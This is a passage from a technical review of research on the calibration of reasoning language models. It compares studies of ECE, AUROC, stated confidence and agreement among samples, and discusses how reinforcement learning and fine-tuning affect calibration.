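ECE improved, but Ma and colleagues conclude that calibration got worse. They rely on positive calibration error, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, and which rose from 0.312 to 0.362 for the token probabilities. Their reasoning is sound, because ECE can fall just because accuracy rises, but their numbers are harder to trust. By their formula, positive calibration error is a part of ECE and can't be larger, yet 0.362 is well above the ECE of 0.248. A mean confidence of 0.98 also can't apply to the answers behind their ECE for the 2024 AIME, because with an accuracy of 0.425 and an ECE of 0.370, mean confidence was at most about 0.80. The different figures must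 come from different calculations or different sets of answers.

The drop in AUROC doesn't depend on these questions of scale. After training, both token probabilities and stated confidence were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, and stated confidence barely separated them.

Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, give a clearer picture, because they define confidence as the probability of a single token, the one that states the decision. They trained three sizes of Qwen3 on 500 questions from CommonsenseQA or 500 content-moderation decisions. One version learned by supervised fine-tuning to output the right option at once. The other learned by GRPO to reason first and then choose. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy and ECE in percent were:

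| Model | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 67.5 / 29.9 | 68.6 / 7.4 | 73.7 / 24.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.0 / 21.0 | 79.1 / 8.8 | 81.8 / 17.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5 / 16.8 | 81.3 / 6.0 | 83.8 / 14.8 |

Accuracy and ECE add up to 97% to 99% for every model, both before training and after GRPO. The models were almost certain of nearly every answer from the start and stayed that way after GRPO, so ECE fell by about as much as accuracy rose. Yaldiz and colleagues also attribute the lower ECE mostly to accuracy. GRPO can't have caused overconfidence that was already there, though earlier reinforcement learning by Qwen's developers may have.

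Supervised fine-tuning gave far better calibration than reinforcement learning, and the advantage held on two test sets from other sources. But the two versions differ in more than their loss, because the supervised model answers directly while the other writes out its reasoning first. A direct answer has to express the model's uncertainty in one token. After a chain of thought that settles on option B, the next token copies that conclusion with a probability close to 1, however weak the reasoning was. Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 chains for each question from the untrained model and found none that ended with a suitably uncertain decision token for reinforcement learning to favour.

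### What agreement measures after a long chain of thought

The same point explains why token probabilities and agreement among samples come apart in reasoning models. The probability that a model gives answer a to question x is an average over all the chains of thought r that it might write:

P(a | x) = Σ_r P(r | x) × P(a | x, r)

When a model reasons before answering, the probability of its final token is P(a | x, r), the probability of answer a given the question x and the one chain r that the model wrote. Agreement among samples estimates P(a | x), which averages over chains. If 70% of chains conclude that the answer is 12, and each of those then gives "12" a probability of 0.99, only about 70% of samples will agree on 12. When a model answers in one token without reasoning, there is no chain to average over, so the token's probability is P(a | x).

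A long chain of thought also changes P(a | x). Suppose a model gives A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time when it answers directly. With long reasoning, it may check both answers in every chain and settle on A in 95% of them. If the checking is good, accuracy may also rise to 95%, and the agreement is well calibrated. If the model settles on A because of the same mistaken belief in every chain, accuracy stays at 60% and the model is overconfident by 35 points. Agreement among samples now measures only how consistently the model chose an answer, not how many it considered. The error can also go the other way, as in the base models that became underconfident with a chain of thought.

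There is little evidence on how well calibrated reasoning models are when confidence is measured by agreement among repeated answers. The 2024 SimpleQA study put the same questions to OpenAI's models repeatedly and tested whether each answer was right as often as it appeared. Zeng and colleagues report that o1 was better calibrated than GPT-4o on the study's factual questions. Both are closed models from one company and differ in unknown ways, so the result is now mainly of historical interest. More recently, Yu and colleagues found that about 97% of unanimous answers were right, but this covers only the highest level of agreement.

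Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, studied ranking alone. They ran three open reasoning models, with 8 to 30 billion parameters, on 17 tasks. They compared stated confidence, agreement, and a combined score that is the plain average of the two. When there were several samples, they averaged the stated confidence over those that gave the most common answer. The AUROCs were:

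| Score and number of samples | Maths | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement, 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement, 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combined, 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Combined, 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

The combined score from two samples beat either signal alone from eight. Part of the reason is that two samples either agree or don't, so agreement only sorts questions into two groups, while stated confidence can also rank questions within each group. With two groups, agreement's AUROC of 0.706 means that right answers were about 41 percentage points more likely than wrong ones to come from an agreeing pair. The two signals were also only weakly correlated at two samples, especially in maths. This fits the idea that a model can use doubts in its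 chain of thought when it states its confidence, even though those doubts don't show in the final answers.

The near tie in maths between a single stated confidence and two-sample agreement is misleading because it comes from the AIME, which has only 60 problems but makes up a third of the average. On the AIME, agreement scored 0.826 and stated confidence 0.664. On the much larger maths section of MMLU-Pro, agreement scored 0.661 and stated confidence 0.787.

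Del and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, at high and low reasoning effort to compare long reasoning with short. For the same total number of tokens, agreement between samples was a much weaker confidence score with long reasoning, while stated confidence still worked well. Both settings use the same weights, so differences in training can't be the cause. However, a fixed number of tokens allows fewer long chains than short ones, and agreement is a coarser score with fewer samples.

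These AUROCs can't be compared with the calibration errors of base models. The sampling temperatures also differ. Del and colleagues sampled two of their models at 0.6, as the developers recommend, whereas the best results for base models come from sampling at 1.

### Which disagreements remain

Some of the contradictions come from using different baselines. Yoon and colleagues stress the improvement over instruct models, while Mei and colleagues, who had no instruct models to compare with, stress how far reasoning models are from good calibration. Both can be right, since R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had an ECE of 0.195 on NonambigQA, which is better than the instruct model's 0.297 but still poor. The results on decision tokens also don't refute those on stated confidence, because a model's final token can have a probability near 1 while its stated confidence is more moderate.

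The results for factual questions are harder to reconcile. Yoon and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues both tested Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and its distilled sibling, using stated confidence and ECE. Yoon and colleagues found the distilled model better calibrated on TriviaQA and NonambigQA, while Zeng and colleagues found it worse on SimpleQA and FreshQA. Refusals only partly explain the difference, since the distilled model was also worse on the questions that both models attempted. Difficulty probably matters too. In Yoon and colleagues' experiments, the distilled model rarely stated a confidence below 55%. That has little effect on calibration when 73% of its answers are right, but would make it severely overconfident on SimpleQA, where about 7% are. However, the instruct model was also overconfident, so difficulty alone doesn't explain why the order reversed. Testing both studies' prompts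 on both kinds of question would help to explain the reversal.

The effect of reinforcement learning on stated confidence is also unresolved. Reinforcement learning raised the AUROC of stated confidence on the AIME from 0.813 to 0.928 in Skywork's model, but lowered it from 0.609 to 0.532 on maths tests in an experiment by Ma and colleagues. Skywork's developers started with a model that already wrote long chains of thought, while Ma and colleagues started with one that didn't. If stated confidence is informative because the model reconsiders its answer in the text, reinforcement learning might improve it in a model that already does this and worsen it in one that doesn't, though no one has tested this directly.

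Developers may be able to avoid the problem by rewarding calibration during training. When Ma and colleagues rewarded the reasoning and the stated confidence separately, average ECE was 0.128, compared with 0.372 after ordinary GRPO, with no loss of accuracy. An earlier method that combined both into a single reward improved calibration but reduced accuracy somewhat.
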